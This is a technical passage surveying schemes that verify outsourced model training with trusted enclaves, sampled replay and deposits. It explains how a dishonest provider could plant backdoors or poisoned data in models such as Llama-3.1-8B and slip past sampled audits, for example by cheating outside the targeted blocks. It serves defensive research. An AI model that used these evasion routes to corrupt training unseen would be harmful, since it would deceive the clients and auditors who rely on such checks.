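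Other replay schemes also check the revealed data against earlier commitments before re-running the training. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), the provider reveals the weights before and after a chosen stage of training. The verifier checks them against the hashes posted earlier, then retrains the stage. In *SciCheck*, the verifier checks a segment's data against the committed Merkle root, re-runs the steps, and measures how far the result is from the committed end weights.

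Hashing the recomputed result works when the replay is bit-exact. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that answers queries with a finished model, using software that always gives identical output for the same input. When someone disputes an answer, several enclaves recompute it and vote on whether the bytes are equal, and an operator who loses the vote forfeits a deposit. If training were as repeatable, the enclave could hash its own final weights and compare the hash with the commitment, without loading the recorded outputs. The check would need no error tolerance, so a provider could not hide changes within one.

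### Why an untrusted provider's hashes are useful

In AFTUNE, the provider computes nearly all the hashes itself. A block that passes therefore shows only that the outputs the provider recorded follow from the inputs it recorded. When a client audits files in cloud storage, it has good reason to trust the hashes because it normally computes them before uploading the files.

Jin and colleagues answer this with a chain of trust between blocks. Each input to the block of layers 9 to 12 during steps 17 to 24 is also an output of one of its neighbours:

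- the activations entering layer 9 are an output of layers 5 to 8 during the same steps;
- the gradient arriving from layer 13 is an output of layers 13 to 16 during the same steps;
- the starting weights and optimizer state are an output of layers 9 to 12 during steps 9 to 16.

Replaying a neighbouring block checks the tensor it shares with the chosen block. The neighbour's own inputs came from other blocks, whose inputs can be traced back in the same way. The chain ends at values the provider could not tailor to this client, namely the published hash of the base model and the client's own hashes of its inputs and labels.

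Each tensor depends only on earlier ones, so the argument is not circular, even though two neighbouring blocks that each cover eight steps depend on each other. Layers 9 to 12 need a gradient from layers 13 to 16, which need activations from layers 9 to 12. In step 17, the activations go up through the model, then the labels determine the loss, and then the gradients come back down. The new weights are first used in step 18.

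Neighbouring blocks share a single hash at their boundary, so a provider cannot tamper with the weights between blocks undetected. Suppose it edits the weights between steps 24 and 25. If it commits to the edited weights, the block ending at step 24 fails, because re-executing that block does not produce them. If it commits to the unedited weights but continues training from the edited ones, the block starting at step 25 fails, because its recorded outputs come from different weights.

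If every block passes, the whole record is therefore a correct training run from the agreed model on the agreed data, apart from differences within the tolerance at each boundary.

The last weights in the record must also match those of the model the client ends up using, as Su and colleagues require. An AFTUNE client that never receives the weights can use the hash of the final weights to audit the model's later answers, which the provider also records block by block.

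Some schemes do not rely on a single party for the starting state. In *Verde* (2025), two providers train the same model, and if their results differ, a referee finds the first step on which they disagree. Both providers have committed to the same state before that step, so the referee can rerun the step from that state and see whose result is right. A client of AFTUNE has only one provider, so it cannot compare the recorded starting state with another provider's.

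### Replaying only some of the blocks

The chain gives its full guarantee when the enclave replays every block, but the method is meant to replay only a few. Three steps of the one-weight model illustrate how this weakens the guarantee. Each step uses the same input and target, and the dishonest provider skips the first update but performs the other two correctly.

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
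|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest run | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.14 | 1.284 |
| Run that skips the first update | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.14 |

Step 2 of the dishonest run starts from 0.5 and arrives at 0.9, which is correct for that starting weight. Step 3 is also correct for its starting weight. All the weights after the initial one are wrong, but a client finds the error only if it replays step 1.

Xia and colleagues also observe that, in fine-tuning generally, a corrupted state can spread through the rest of the run without invalidating any later step, because the provider computes those steps correctly from the altered state. They add that a checkpoint's valid hash does not certify anything about the history before it.

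*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) raises this objection against proof-of-learning, an earlier scheme in which a trainer logs checkpoints and a verifier re-executes some of the steps between them. An attacker can place valid updates inside a larger, invalid sequence, and a verifier that replays only the valid ones will accept the whole sequence. Checking a subset would be enough only if the validity of its updates implied the validity of the others. In the one-weight run, step 1 can be invalid even when steps 2 and 3 are valid.

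Jin and colleagues accept that if the client never checks a bad block, the damage to that block is done. But they say that its fixed hashes become "new trust anchors" for checking the neighbouring blocks, and that any new attack elsewhere would still be detectable. They conclude that AFTUNE gives the same security guarantees as an audit of stored files.

The provider cannot change the bad block's hashes afterwards, so the enclave can still check whether the next block follows from them, and a second attack would still produce a second failing block. But these hashes are not anchors in the way the base model and the client's data are, because the correctness of those two does not depend on the provider's training. If the bad block produced backdoored weights, its hash commits to those weights, and later blocks pass because they were correctly trained from them.

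Corruption can also do more harm in training than in file storage. A corrupted segment in a file archive damages only that segment, but a corrupted block in a training run can spoil the finished model, even though only that block would fail an audit. A provider that wants a backdoor can edit some weights once and do everything else correctly. Jin and colleagues tested two published methods of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B, editing four layers in each case. Replaying the two affected blocks showed large deviations from the clean values, so a client that picked either block would have detected the attack. The chance of picking one depends on how many blocks the client samples and whether it can guess where an attack is likely.

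Partial replay therefore works only as long as the provider cannot tell which blocks the client will pick.

Replaying longer stretches makes a single bad step easier to catch. In the scheme of Xia and colleagues, the auditor picks a step and replays training from the nearest earlier checkpoint through that step. With a checkpoint every ten steps, an auditor that picks step 37 starts from the checkpoint at step 30 and repeats steps 31 to 37. If the provider cheated at step 33, the auditor would detect it by picking any step from 33 to 40. Auditing step 37 would not reveal cheating at step 28, because the checkpoint at step 30 already contains its effects.

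AFTUNE also replays from earlier checkpoints when the provider has saved only some of them, but the provider runs this replay outside the enclave. With the default settings, the provider may have to repeat up to 56 steps to rebuild a block's starting weights. If it cheated during those steps in the original training, it can repeat the cheating exactly and produce weights that match the committed hash. The enclave then checks only the block's own eight steps, so it does not detect the earlier cheating. The system of Ge and colleagues never has to rebuild a starting state, because the enclave keeps the weights and optimizer state throughout training.

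## Checking steps while training is still running

In GOAT and the system of Ge and colleagues, the enclave holds the weights and applies each update during training. The GPU only computes gradients, and the enclave checks a random sample of them by recomputing it.

This arrangement leaves the provider fewer ways to cheat. It can't skip an update, edit the weights between steps or use a different learning rate, because the enclave handles the weight updates. The provider can still send a false gradient, and if the enclave doesn't check that step, the gradient enters the weights and all later steps build on it, much as later blocks in AFTUNE build on a bad block that nobody replayed.

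### GOAT and GINN

GOAT is the early form of this design. Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin (2022) published a revised version as *GINN*. They wanted to protect training on data that isn't secret, such as public photographs of traffic signs, against someone who plants a backdoor.

The client first attests the enclave and sends it the key to an encrypted dataset. The enclave decrypts and checks the data, gives the GPU a plain copy, and sets the weights to random starting values. Each training step then runs as follows:

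1. The enclave sends the GPU random seeds, which determine the batch and the random choices inside layers, such as dropout.
2. The GPU runs the forward and backward passes and returns the gradient.
3. The enclave clips the gradient, which means forcing it into a narrow range, and updates the weights.
4. It stores a snapshot of the new state outside the enclave, with a cryptographic tag that reveals any later change.
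5. It decides at random whether to check the step, and if so adds the job to a queue.

To check step 500, the enclave loads the snapshot from the end of step 499, regenerates the batch and the dropout choices from the seeds, computes the gradient and compares it with the GPU's. The GPU continues training during the check. If no check fails, the enclave signs a hash that covers the final weights, the model's version number, the dataset and the client's public key.

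The seeds are meant to stop the provider from choosing its own training batches. If it could choose them, it could select examples that change the model in harmful ways, and its results would still pass every recomputation because the gradients would be correct.

The enclave is slow, but it can apply the weight update at every step because an update takes only a few operations per weight. Computing the gradient takes nearly all the computation, so the GPU does it. On ResNet34, an image-recognition model, the GPU trained on about 60 images per second, while the enclave alone trained on about 1.5.

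### Why clipping forces an attacker to cheat often

Random checks are weak against an attacker who needs only one bad step. In the model with a single weight of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, an attacker can move the weight to 5 in one step by having the GPU report a gradient of −45. If the enclave clips gradients to between −1 and 1, the weight moves by at most 0.1 per step, so the attacker has to send false gradients for at least 45 steps, any of which the enclave may check.

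Clipping also slows honest training. The correct gradient in that example was −4, which would have moved the weight to 0.9, but with clipping the weight moves only to 0.6.

The calculation applies to plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimizer AdamW is based on, divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so shrinking all the gradients by the same factor barely changes the updates. With Adam, clipping mainly limits how far a false gradient can exceed the correctly computed ones before it.

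Asvadishirehjini and colleagues tested the idea on backdoors in small image classifiers trained on the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (traffic signs) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Their attacker trained honestly for the first 20%, 50% or 90% of the epochs. It next added images with a trigger pattern to each batch, all labelled as one target class, until the backdoor worked. It then returned to honest training and resumed the attack whenever the backdoor faded. They trained more than 600 models and analysed the 267 in which the attack succeeded and accuracy on normal images stayed high.

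The model learned a large patch of several colours in the fewest steps of any trigger. Colour filters over the whole image took many more steps, since the model had to learn to tell the filtered image from a nearly identical original. The effect of an attack early in training tended to fade once the attack stopped, and late in training the learning rate was too low for an attack to move the weights far. Attacks at randomly chosen steps failed. For a 99.9% chance of catching the attacks that worked, the enclave had to check up to roughly 4% of the steps on MNIST, 6% on GTSRB and 20% on CIFAR-10.

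Clipping did less well in their largest test, which used photographs from ImageNet. They retrained the last layers of ResNet34 while an attacker planted a backdoor affecting ten classes. The attack took 280 malicious steps with a clipping limit of either 5 or 2, so neither limit seems to have slowed the attacker. A limit of 0.0005 raised the number to 2,540, but accuracy on clean images fell from 71% to 57%. Even without an attack, this limit lowered accuracy by about eleven percentage points. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, limits of 0.001 and 0.0005 made almost no difference to honest training, provided the learning rate suited the task.

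These attackers were also fairly weak, because they sent genuine gradients computed on poisoned batches. A provider that controls the GPU can send any numbers that fit within the limit. Ge and colleagues tested such an attacker in private training, where the motive is to avoid the accuracy loss caused by noise. Their attacker also trains a second model without noise. At each malicious step, it searches for the permitted gradient that will bring the official model closest to the second one after the optimizer's update. It also attacks at the point in training when a manipulated gradient has the most lasting effect.

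Fifty steps make up at most 1% of the run on the language and CIFAR-10 tasks. When 50 steps were malicious, accuracy or text quality rose by less than one point on every task except a small one on shopping records, where it rose by about 2.3 points. Ge and colleagues therefore tolerate up to about 50 malicious steps and design their checks to catch providers that cheat more often.

That threshold doesn't hold at every level of privacy. On CIFAR-10, 120 malicious steps out of 5,000 achieved little under strong privacy settings. Under the weakest setting tested, the same number raised accuracy from 72% to 85%, about two-thirds of the way to the 92% reached by a model trained without noise. The experiments measure what a company gains in accuracy, but someone who wants the model to leak a particular person's record could do much more harm with the same number of steps.

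### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of the work in a training step consists of multiplying matrices. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a product that takes far less work than computing it. Suppose the GPU reports that $AB = C$. The enclave picks a random vector $r$ and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

Computing both sides requires only matrix-vector products. For two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, ordinary multiplication takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the test takes about 50 million.

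Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix},$$

and suppose the GPU reports 51 instead of 50 in the last place. With $r=(2,3)$, the enclave computes $Br=(28,38)$ and then $A(Br)=(104,236)$. The reported matrix gives $Cr=(104,239)$, so the enclave has found an error. If it had drawn $r=(2,0)$, the false entry would have been multiplied by zero and both sides would have been $(38,86)$.

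A wrong product passes the test with probability at most $1/|S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of values each entry of $r$ can take. Repeating the test $k$ times with new vectors lowers the bound to $1/|S|^k$. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues state a much smaller probability, $1/|S|^{mk}$, for a step with $m$ products, but this is right only if the GPU falsified all $m$ of them. If it falsified only one, the other products are correct, so their tests always pass and give no extra protection.

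The speedup in practice was modest. Checking a training step on ImageNet became about 2.2 times faster for VGG, an older image-recognition model with very large matrices, and about 1.2 times faster for ResNet. On the small CIFAR-10 images, the test made the forward pass slower. The enclave still has to do the rest of the work in each layer and load every product that the GPU returns. It also has to recompute the products with $r$ at each step because the weights keep changing, whereas Slalom checks a finished model with fixed weights and can compute some of these products in advance.

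The savings from Freivalds' algorithm and from sampling multiply. If the enclave checks a tenth of the steps on VGG, it does about 1/22 of the work of computing every step itself. On ResNet34, the enclave checks about 1.8 images per second. Checking a tenth of the steps would therefore let it keep up with a GPU that trains on 18 images per second, but the GPU in the experiment trained on 60, so the enclave could keep pace only by checking about 3% of the steps. If it checks more, the queue grows and the client has to wait for the certificate.

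A harder problem is that the test assumes exact arithmetic. It works over a finite field, such as whole numbers modulo a prime, where nothing is rounded. GPUs train with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. Suppose a machine keeps only two digits and rounds after every operation. In the example with $r=(2,3)$, the second entry of $A(Br)$ is then $84+150=234$, which rounds to 230. For the correct $C$, the second entry of $Cr$ is $86+150=236$, which rounds to 240, so the honest GPU fails the test. The false entry also doesn't change the result, because $51\times3=153$ rounds to 150, the same as $50\times3$.

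Real formats keep more digits but have the same problem. The enclave has to accept small differences between the two sides, and the formula for the chance of missing an error no longer applies to errors that small. *GINN* states that the matrices must come from a field but sets no tolerance for floating-point numbers.

### The protocol of Ge and colleagues

Six years after GOAT, Ge and colleagues use the same division of work for differentially private training, with a precise order of events. The enclave and the GPU start from the same weights and the same seed for choosing batches. At each step:

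1. The GPU computes a gradient for every example, caps the length of each one, averages them, and commits to the average by sending it to the enclave with the list of examples used.
2. The enclave compares the list with its own and ends the run if the average is longer than the cap. An average of capped gradients can't exceed the cap, so an honest GPU always passes, apart from a tiny allowance for rounding.
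3. The enclave secretly tosses a weighted coin that selects, for example, one step in ten for checking.
4. If the coin selects the step, the enclave saves the state it needs to repeat it and puts the job in a queue.
5. The enclave releases the seed for this step's noise. Both sides generate the noise from it and update their copies of the weights.

The enclave must receive the gradient before it tosses the coin that decides whether to check the step. AFTUNE's hashes must come before the choice of blocks for the same reason: a provider that knew the outcome in advance could cheat on everything that wouldn't be checked. The provider can't steal the outcome early because it doesn't exist until the gradient has arrived. The provider may later notice that the enclave is busy and infer that it is checking the last step, but by then the provider can't change that gradient, and the next toss is independent.

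The GPU also has to send its gradient before it has access to the noise seed. Suppose the correct gradient for a weight is 0.3 and the noise will be 0.5. With the seed, the GPU could compute the noise in advance and send −0.2, which is within a cap of 1. The enclave would then add the noise and get 0.3, the gradient without any privacy protection. Only a check of that step would detect the substitution.

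The seed is sent before the check finishes so that the GPU doesn't sit idle while the enclave recomputes a gradient. The update is provisional until the check is complete. A false gradient may influence many later steps before the enclave checks it, but one failure ends the run, and the enclave issues no certificate until it has completed every job in the queue. The enclave tolerates small rounding differences when it compares gradients, but it keeps a running total of them so that a provider can't exploit the allowance indefinitely.

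Sending averages and seeds also keeps traffic low. For a batch of 256 examples, the GPU sends one averaged gradient instead of 256 individual ones. The enclave sends back a short seed instead of the updated weights. The GPU can then train on its own copy of the weights, but only the enclave's copy receives the certificate.

The queue stays short if the enclave has enough workers. With a share $p$ of steps to check, a checking time $T_{\text{check}}$ and a step time $T_{\text{step}}$, the number of workers $n$ must satisfy

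$$n \ge \frac{p\,T_{\text{check}}}{T_{\text{step}}}.$$

If a check takes 20 times as long as a training step and the enclave checks one step in ten, two workers are enough to keep up with training. With too few workers, the queue reaches its limit and training has to pause.

A company might also start again with a fresh enclave after a failed check. Ge and colleagues have the enclave record the failure in permanent storage, so that it can't certify a later run. This works only if the platform provides such storage and prevents the company from restoring an older version of it. Without that protection, a company could repeat a dishonest run until one happened to pass, although each attempt would take computing time.

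### Sampled checks in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server. The server has no access to the data or the training process, so a participant can pretend to have trained. Several systems put the checker in an enclave on the participant's machine.

Zhang, Li and colleagues presented TrustFL in *Enabling Execution Assurance of Federated Learning at Untrusted Participants* in 2020, the same year as GOAT. Each participant trains on a GPU, and the enclave then verifies samples of the work. According to *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2023), participants commit to their training with a Merkle tree, and a "dynamic-yet-deterministic" rule selects fresh training data. This should prevent a participant from handing in an old result, since the enclave can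 work out which examples belong to the current round. The survey reports that TrustFL is 10 to 100 times as fast as training entirely in an enclave.

Its successor, TrustFL+ (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), deals with rounding differences between GPUs and enclaves, as Ge and colleagues note in their overview of earlier systems.

In *TEE-based Selective Testing of Local Workers in Federated Learning Systems*, Zhang and Muhr (2021) check much smaller pieces. They divide each layer into stages that apply one kind of operation to many inputs. The participant computes a whole stage and commits to all its results with a Merkle tree. The enclave then picks as few as two of the results, asks for their inputs, and recomputes the chosen results. For a layer with a 256-by-256 input, testing took the enclave 0.36 milliseconds, while computing the whole layer there took 77. Hashing added 14% to the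 participant's work.

Two tests would rarely find a single false result among thousands, so the scheme relies on a deposit that the participant loses if a test fails. The deposit is worth up to twice the cost of the most expensive stage. A participant that fakes a thousandth of the operations saves a thousandth of the cost, but has about two chances in a thousand of losing a deposit larger than the whole cost. Someone who fakes operations to save computing time therefore loses money on average. The deposit is too small to deter someone who values a backdoor more than the price of one stage.

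### Looking for unusual updates

*VERITRAIN* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) considers a cloud company that charges for more epochs than it runs. After training, the company sends the weights from the end of every epoch to an enclave, which checks whether this history looks like real training without recomputing any of it.

The first of the enclave's two tests uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and restore it. The verifier trains it on weight histories from genuine runs of the same kind of model. It restores similar histories well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests a fake, such as weights copied from a model for another task.

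The second test detects weights that were filled in with random numbers. To skip most of the training, a company might train for three epochs, calculate the average and spread of each weight, and fill in the remaining epochs with random numbers from that range. If a weight went from 0.50 to 0.42 to 0.37, the invented values would scatter around 0.43, whereas real training would probably have continued from 0.37 in smaller steps. The augmented Dickey–Fuller test, a standard statistical test, distinguishes a series that fluctuates around a fixed level from one that drifts.

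This method takes much less computation than replay and doesn't need exact arithmetic, but it checks less. Training on poisoned data or with a planted backdoor can still produce a normal history. The verifier also needs genuine training histories for the same model and a comparable dataset. These are easy to get for the small image classifiers in the experiments but hard for a proprietary language model that only one company trains.

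### Compared with replay after training

Both arrangements can keep the weights and the data from the client. An enclave that checks during training must also hide each coin toss from the provider until the gradient has arrived. If a flaw in the enclave lets the provider predict the tosses, the provider can cheat on every unchecked step. When the client chooses blocks after training, there is no choice to leak while the provider is deciding where to cheat.

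Checking during training takes less storage. The enclave needs the current state and the snapshots for steps still in the queue, and it can delete each snapshot once its step is checked. An AFTUNE provider has to keep hundreds of gigabytes even for a small job. But after the snapshots are deleted, a client with later doubts has only the signed certificate, while an AFTUNE client can ask for more blocks to be checked as long as the provider keeps the record.

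The speed comparison depends on how many weights the provider trains. Ge and colleagues report slowdowns of 4.4% to 14.9% on language models when the enclave checks a tenth of the steps, but they used LoRA, so the gradients were small. If a provider trained all eight billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B, the GPU would have to send the enclave 16 GB at every step, at two bytes per weight. The enclave would also have to update all those weights on a CPU within the time of a step, which was about 0.6 seconds for that model in the AFTUNE experiments. Ge and colleagues gave their enclave 512 GB of memory because it must be able to recompute a gradient for the whole model, whereas AFTUNE's enclave needs to hold only a few layers.

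Checking during training can save computing time because a failed check stops the run. In some schemes, replay afterwards requires a second full run. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, an auditor repeats the training, and if the results differ, a binary search finds the first step at which the two runs diverged. For a run of a million steps, the search takes about 20 comparisons, but the auditor needs hardware that can train the model.

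The two arrangements also differ in who has to be available and when. An enclave in the training loop must run from the first step to the last, and if it crashes, the GPUs halt. The client can attest it at the start, go offline, and read the certificate at the end. With replay, training doesn't depend on the enclave, but the client has to choose the blocks, and the provider has to stay in business and keep its files until the client has finished checking.

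## Choosing which blocks to check and calculating the chance of detection

An AFTUNE client chooses which blocks to check after training, while the enclave in Ge and colleagues' system randomly decides at every step whether to check that step. Either method can miss every bad block, and the chance of that depends mainly on how many bad blocks there are and how much of the record is checked.

### Drawing blocks at random

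Suppose a record has five blocks, two of them bad, and the client checks two different blocks at random. The first is good with probability 3/5. If it is good, two of the remaining four blocks are good, so the second is also good with probability 2/4. The client therefore misses both bad blocks with probability 3/5 × 2/4 = 0.3 and catches the provider with probability 0.7.

For $N$ blocks, $k$ bad ones and $m$ checks, the same reasoning gives the formula that Jin and colleagues use:

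$$P_{\text{miss}} = \frac{N-k}{N}\cdot\frac{N-k-1}{N-1}\cdots\frac{N-k-m+1}{N-m+1} = \frac{\binom{N-k}{m}}{\binom{N}{m}}.$$

It assumes that a bad block always fails its replay. If the client checks only a small part of the record, the share of bad blocks among the remaining ones hardly changes from one draw to the next. Each factor is then about $1-\rho$, where $\rho = k/N$, and

$$P_{\text{miss}} \approx (1-\rho)^m \approx e^{-\rho m}.$$

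The last form also needs $\rho$ to be small. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a provider corrupts 100 of 1,000 blocks and the client checks 10. The exact formula gives a 65.3% chance of detection, $(1-\rho)^m$ gives 65.1%, and the exponential gives 63.2%. The picture changes quickly when there are fewer bad blocks:

| Bad blocks among 1,000 | Chance that 10 checks find one | Checks needed for a 99% chance |
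|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 43 |
| 10 | 10% | 368 |
| 1 | 1% | 990 |

The approximation gives 44 checks for the top row, which is close enough. It fails badly for a single bad block. Jin and colleagues recommend it when the share of bad blocks is small, and one in a thousand is small, yet it puts the chance of detection after 990 checks at only 63%. The reason is that it lets the client draw the same block twice, which matters once the client checks most of the record. For a few bad blocks, a better approximation is

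$$P_{\text{miss}} \approx \left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)^k,$$

because each bad block escapes with probability $1-m/N$. This is exact for $k=1$.

A provider that skips a tenth of the work to save computing time corrupts roughly a tenth of the recorded blocks, so a few dozen checks are enough to catch it. Someone who edits the weights once to plant a backdoor may corrupt only one or two blocks, and the client then has to replay nearly every block to find them. Replaying one block takes an enclave about 48 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B, so 43 checks take about 35 minutes and 990 checks take about 13 hours.

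Jin and colleagues argue that the deterrent is stronger than these figures suggest, because one detection destroys trust for good and repeated audits push the chance of detection towards certainty. Auditing the same record again with new draws does raise that chance, just as checking more blocks in one audit would. Auditing separate jobs helps only if the provider cheats in many of them. With one bad block per 1,000 and ten checks per job, a provider that plants one backdoor in one job has a 1% chance of being caught, while one that cheats in 100 jobs gets caught with probability $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. By then the client may have put dozens of corrupted models to use.

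### One coin toss per step

When the enclave checks each step independently with probability $p$, a bad step escapes with probability $1-p$. If $M$ steps are bad, the enclave catches at least one with probability

$$P_{\text{detect}} = 1-(1-p)^M.$$

This is the earlier approximation for few bad blocks, with $p$ in place of $m/N$, so the result no longer depends on the length of the run. Ge and colleagues set $p=0.1$ and design for $M=50$ bad steps, which gives a detection chance of $1-0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%. The chance would be only 41% with five bad steps and 10% with one.

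The formula also holds against a provider that changes its plans during training, because the provider has to commit to each gradient before the enclave randomly decides whether to check that step. Making this decision independently for each step is safer than using a fixed quota of checks, because a provider that could tell from the enclave's activity that the quota was used up could cheat without being checked for the rest of the run.

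The 99.5% chance of detection applies to the language tasks. For the image dataset CIFAR-10, where checks are much slower relative to training, Ge and colleagues measured the overhead at $p=0.02$ and $p=0.05$. If 50 steps are bad, the enclave has a 64% chance of catching at least one at the lower rate and a 92% chance at the higher rate.

The enclave can also vary the rate during training. For a fixed set $F$ of bad steps and a checking rate $p_t$ at step $t$, the chance of detection becomes

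$$P_{\text{detect}} = 1-\prod_{t\in F}(1-p_t).$$

Ge and colleagues suggest raising the checking rate when cheating is most valuable. They calculate that the best time to attack is about a fifth of the way through training for the language model RoBERTa and a tenth of the way for GPT-2. Suppose the enclave checks 30% of the steps in the most sensitive fifth of a run and 5% elsewhere. The average rate is still 10%, but the chance of catching five bad steps in the sensitive part rises from 41% to 83%. In the rest of the run it falls to 23%, so the uneven rate helps only if the enclave's operator has correctly identified the sensitive part.

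### How long a run GOAT's example needs

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues derive the share of steps that GOAT's enclave must check. In their model, a run has $B$ steps and each is corrupt with probability $p_c$. The enclave checks a share $p_v$ of them, rounded up to $\lceil Bp_v\rceil$ steps, and finds nothing wrong with probability $(1-p_c)^{\lceil Bp_v\rceil}$. To catch the provider with probability at least $p_i$, it needs

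$$(1-p_c)^{\lceil Bp_v\rceil} \le 1-p_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lceil Bp_v\rceil \ge \frac{\log(1-p_i)}{\log(1-p_c)}.$$

The inequality turns round because $\log(1-p_c)$ is negative. Rounding up adds less than one step, which leads to their theorem:

$$p_v > \frac{1}{B}\left(\frac{\log(1-p_i)}{\log(1-p_c)}-1\right).$$

Some checks, such as Freivalds' test for matrix products, can miss a bad step with probability $\alpha$. In that case, $(1-\alpha)p_c$ replaces $p_c$, which barely changes the result when $\alpha$ is tiny.

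The theorem fixes the number of checks, so the share of steps checked depends on the length of the run. In the paper's main example, an attacker cheats in "five steps out of a hundred thousand" and the enclave catches it with more than 99.9% probability by checking a tenth of the steps. For a cheating rate of $p_c=0.00005$ and a detection probability of $p_i=0.999$, the formula gives about 138,000 checks. That is a tenth of the steps only if the run has about 1.4 million steps, in which case the attacker cheats in about 69 of them.

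In a run of 100,000 steps with five bad ones, checking 10% of the steps would catch the attacker only 41% of the time. Reaching 99.9% would require checking 75% of the steps. The 22-fold saving on VGG also assumes that 10% of the steps are checked, so it too depends on a long run.

The paper's appendix shows that its analysis was intended for long runs, since it plots the required share for 200 epochs over datasets of 60,000 and one million examples. With a million examples, 1.4 million steps correspond to batches of about 145 examples, an ordinary size. With 60,000 examples, each batch would have only eight or nine. The example therefore works for a large training job but not for fine-tuning. The job of three epochs over 100,000 samples has 18,750 steps at 16 samples per batch. At the same cheating rate, about one step would be bad, and the enclave would catch it one time in ten.

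In the model, the bad steps are spread at random, whereas the successful attackers in the GOAT experiments concentrated theirs. This difference doesn't affect detection as long as the enclave chooses what to check at random, so 50 bad steps in a row are as easy to catch as 50 scattered ones.

### Choosing blocks to suit the threat

An AFTUNE client can choose blocks to suit the threat instead of sampling evenly. Jin and colleagues suggest checking the input block at every step to detect poisoned data, one layer block at every step to detect a substituted model, and a few random blocks to detect skipped training.

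The advice on poisoned data is based on where the error appears in the record. Suppose a provider adds poisoned examples during steps 17 to 24 and computes everything correctly from them. The blocks for layers 5 to 32 pass because they are computed correctly from the poisoned activations. Only the block for layers 1 to 4 fails, because its input doesn't match the client's hash of the data. A client would find the problem one time in eight by replaying one random layer block for those steps, but every time by always replaying the input block.

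Jin and colleagues describe the input blocks as a small fraction of the record. For Llama-3.1-8B with four layers per block, one block in eight is an input block. The three-epoch job has about 18,750 blocks, including 2,344 input blocks. Checking all the input blocks would keep a single enclave busy for about 31 hours.

The client can compare batch hashes for every step without an enclave, because it already has the provider's committed hashes and can compute the hashes of its own batches. The replay is necessary to catch a provider that records the correct batch but computes the output of layer 4 from a different one.

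Even so, a provider can evade this strategy by cheating in a later block. It can process the correct batch through layers 1 to 4, record the correct output, and then feed activations from a poisoned batch into layers 5 to 8. The input block passes the check, but the second block is wrong and the upper 28 layers train on poisoned data. The check also misses wrong labels, because labels enter through the loss at the top of the model. To cover them, the client would also have to replay the last layer block, making two blocks in eight. An edit to the weights can be in any layer, including those outside these two blocks.

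Jin and colleagues reply that an attacker can't know the client's strategy at the time of the attack. But they assume a provider that fully understands AFTUNE, and they recommend these strategies by name. Such a provider could guess that a client worried about poisoning will check the input blocks. The client should therefore combine any targeted checks with random ones over the whole record, and expect only the detection rates calculated above from the random ones.

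Replaying one random layer block per step block works well when the cheating affects every layer. In the 128-block Llama run, this takes 16 checks. If all eight layer blocks in one step block are bad, the client is certain to check one of them, whereas 16 checks drawn at random from the whole record would include one about two-thirds of the time. If only one of the 128 blocks is bad, both methods have a one-in-eight chance of finding it.

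A provider can skip epochs or return an untrained base model and still produce commitments by hashing old weights. Replaying a few random blocks exposes this. In the example of a client that pays for three epochs and gets a sixth of the work, about five-sixths of the promised blocks are missing or false. The chance that three random checks all miss these blocks is $(1/6)^3$, or about 0.5%, provided the tolerance is tight enough to expose a skipped update.

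### Who draws the sample

In AFTUNE, the client draws the sample privately, so it can vary its strategy and hide how many blocks it will check. But if the provider keeps only the chosen blocks after each stage of training, the client's early requests can reveal its strategy for later stages, as when it requests only input blocks in the first stage.

An outsider can't verify a private draw. If a regulator relies on an audit that someone else carried out, it may worry that the auditor and the provider agreed on the blocks beforehand. In the scheme of Su and colleagues, called OVIG, nobody chooses. The provider first posts the Merkle root of the final model, $R_{\text{model}}$, and the root of all the saved training states, $R_{\text{state}}$. The protocol then waits for a public random value, $\rho_{\text{post}}$, such as the hash of a later block on a blockchain, and computes a seed:

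$$\rho_{\text{audit}} = H(\text{"audit"} \,\|\, R_{\text{model}} \,\|\, R_{\text{state}} \,\|\, \rho_{\text{post}}).$$

The committee replays $q=\lceil \phi K\rceil$ of the $K$ intervals, where $\phi$ is the audit share. The seed determines which intervals are selected, and anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm the selection.

Without the later value, the provider could easily find a sample that misses every corrupted interval. If it had corrupted a tenth of the intervals, a sample of 44 would miss them all about 1% of the time, so the provider would need to try only about 100 small changes to a saved state to find a seed that avoids them. Some risk remains if the provider can influence the public value, for example by paying a blockchain operator to discard blocks with inconvenient hashes.

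Su and colleagues also use a seed from the commitments to choose which gradient entries to compare in each check. A provider that knew these positions in advance could put its changes elsewhere. The part of Qwen3-4B they train has 24.9 million gradient entries. Summarising the differences over all of them takes 7.3 seconds per check, while a random sample of 200,000 takes 0.04 seconds. They calculate that the sample's percentiles are within about half a percentage point of the true ones at 99% confidence.

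### Making cheating unprofitable

Su and colleagues don't try to catch every cheat. They require a deposit large enough that cheating loses money on average. The client pays a reward $R$ if every sampled interval passes. If one fails, the provider loses the reward and an amount $L$ from its deposit. Honest training costs $C_{\text{train}}$, and an honest provider fails the audit with a small probability $\eta$, because of rounding differences. Its expected profit is

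$$U_{\text{honest}} = (1-\eta)R - C_{\text{train}} - \eta L.$$

A dishonest provider spends only $C_{\text{dev}}$ and gains a private value $V$ if it gets away with it, for example from a working backdoor. If the audit catches it with probability $p$, its expected profit is

$$U_{\text{dishonest}} = (1-p)(R+V) - C_{\text{dev}} - pL.$$

Subtracting the two shows that honesty pays better when

$$(p-\eta)(R+L) > (C_{\text{train}}-C_{\text{dev}}) + (1-p)V,$$

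and solving for the deposit gives

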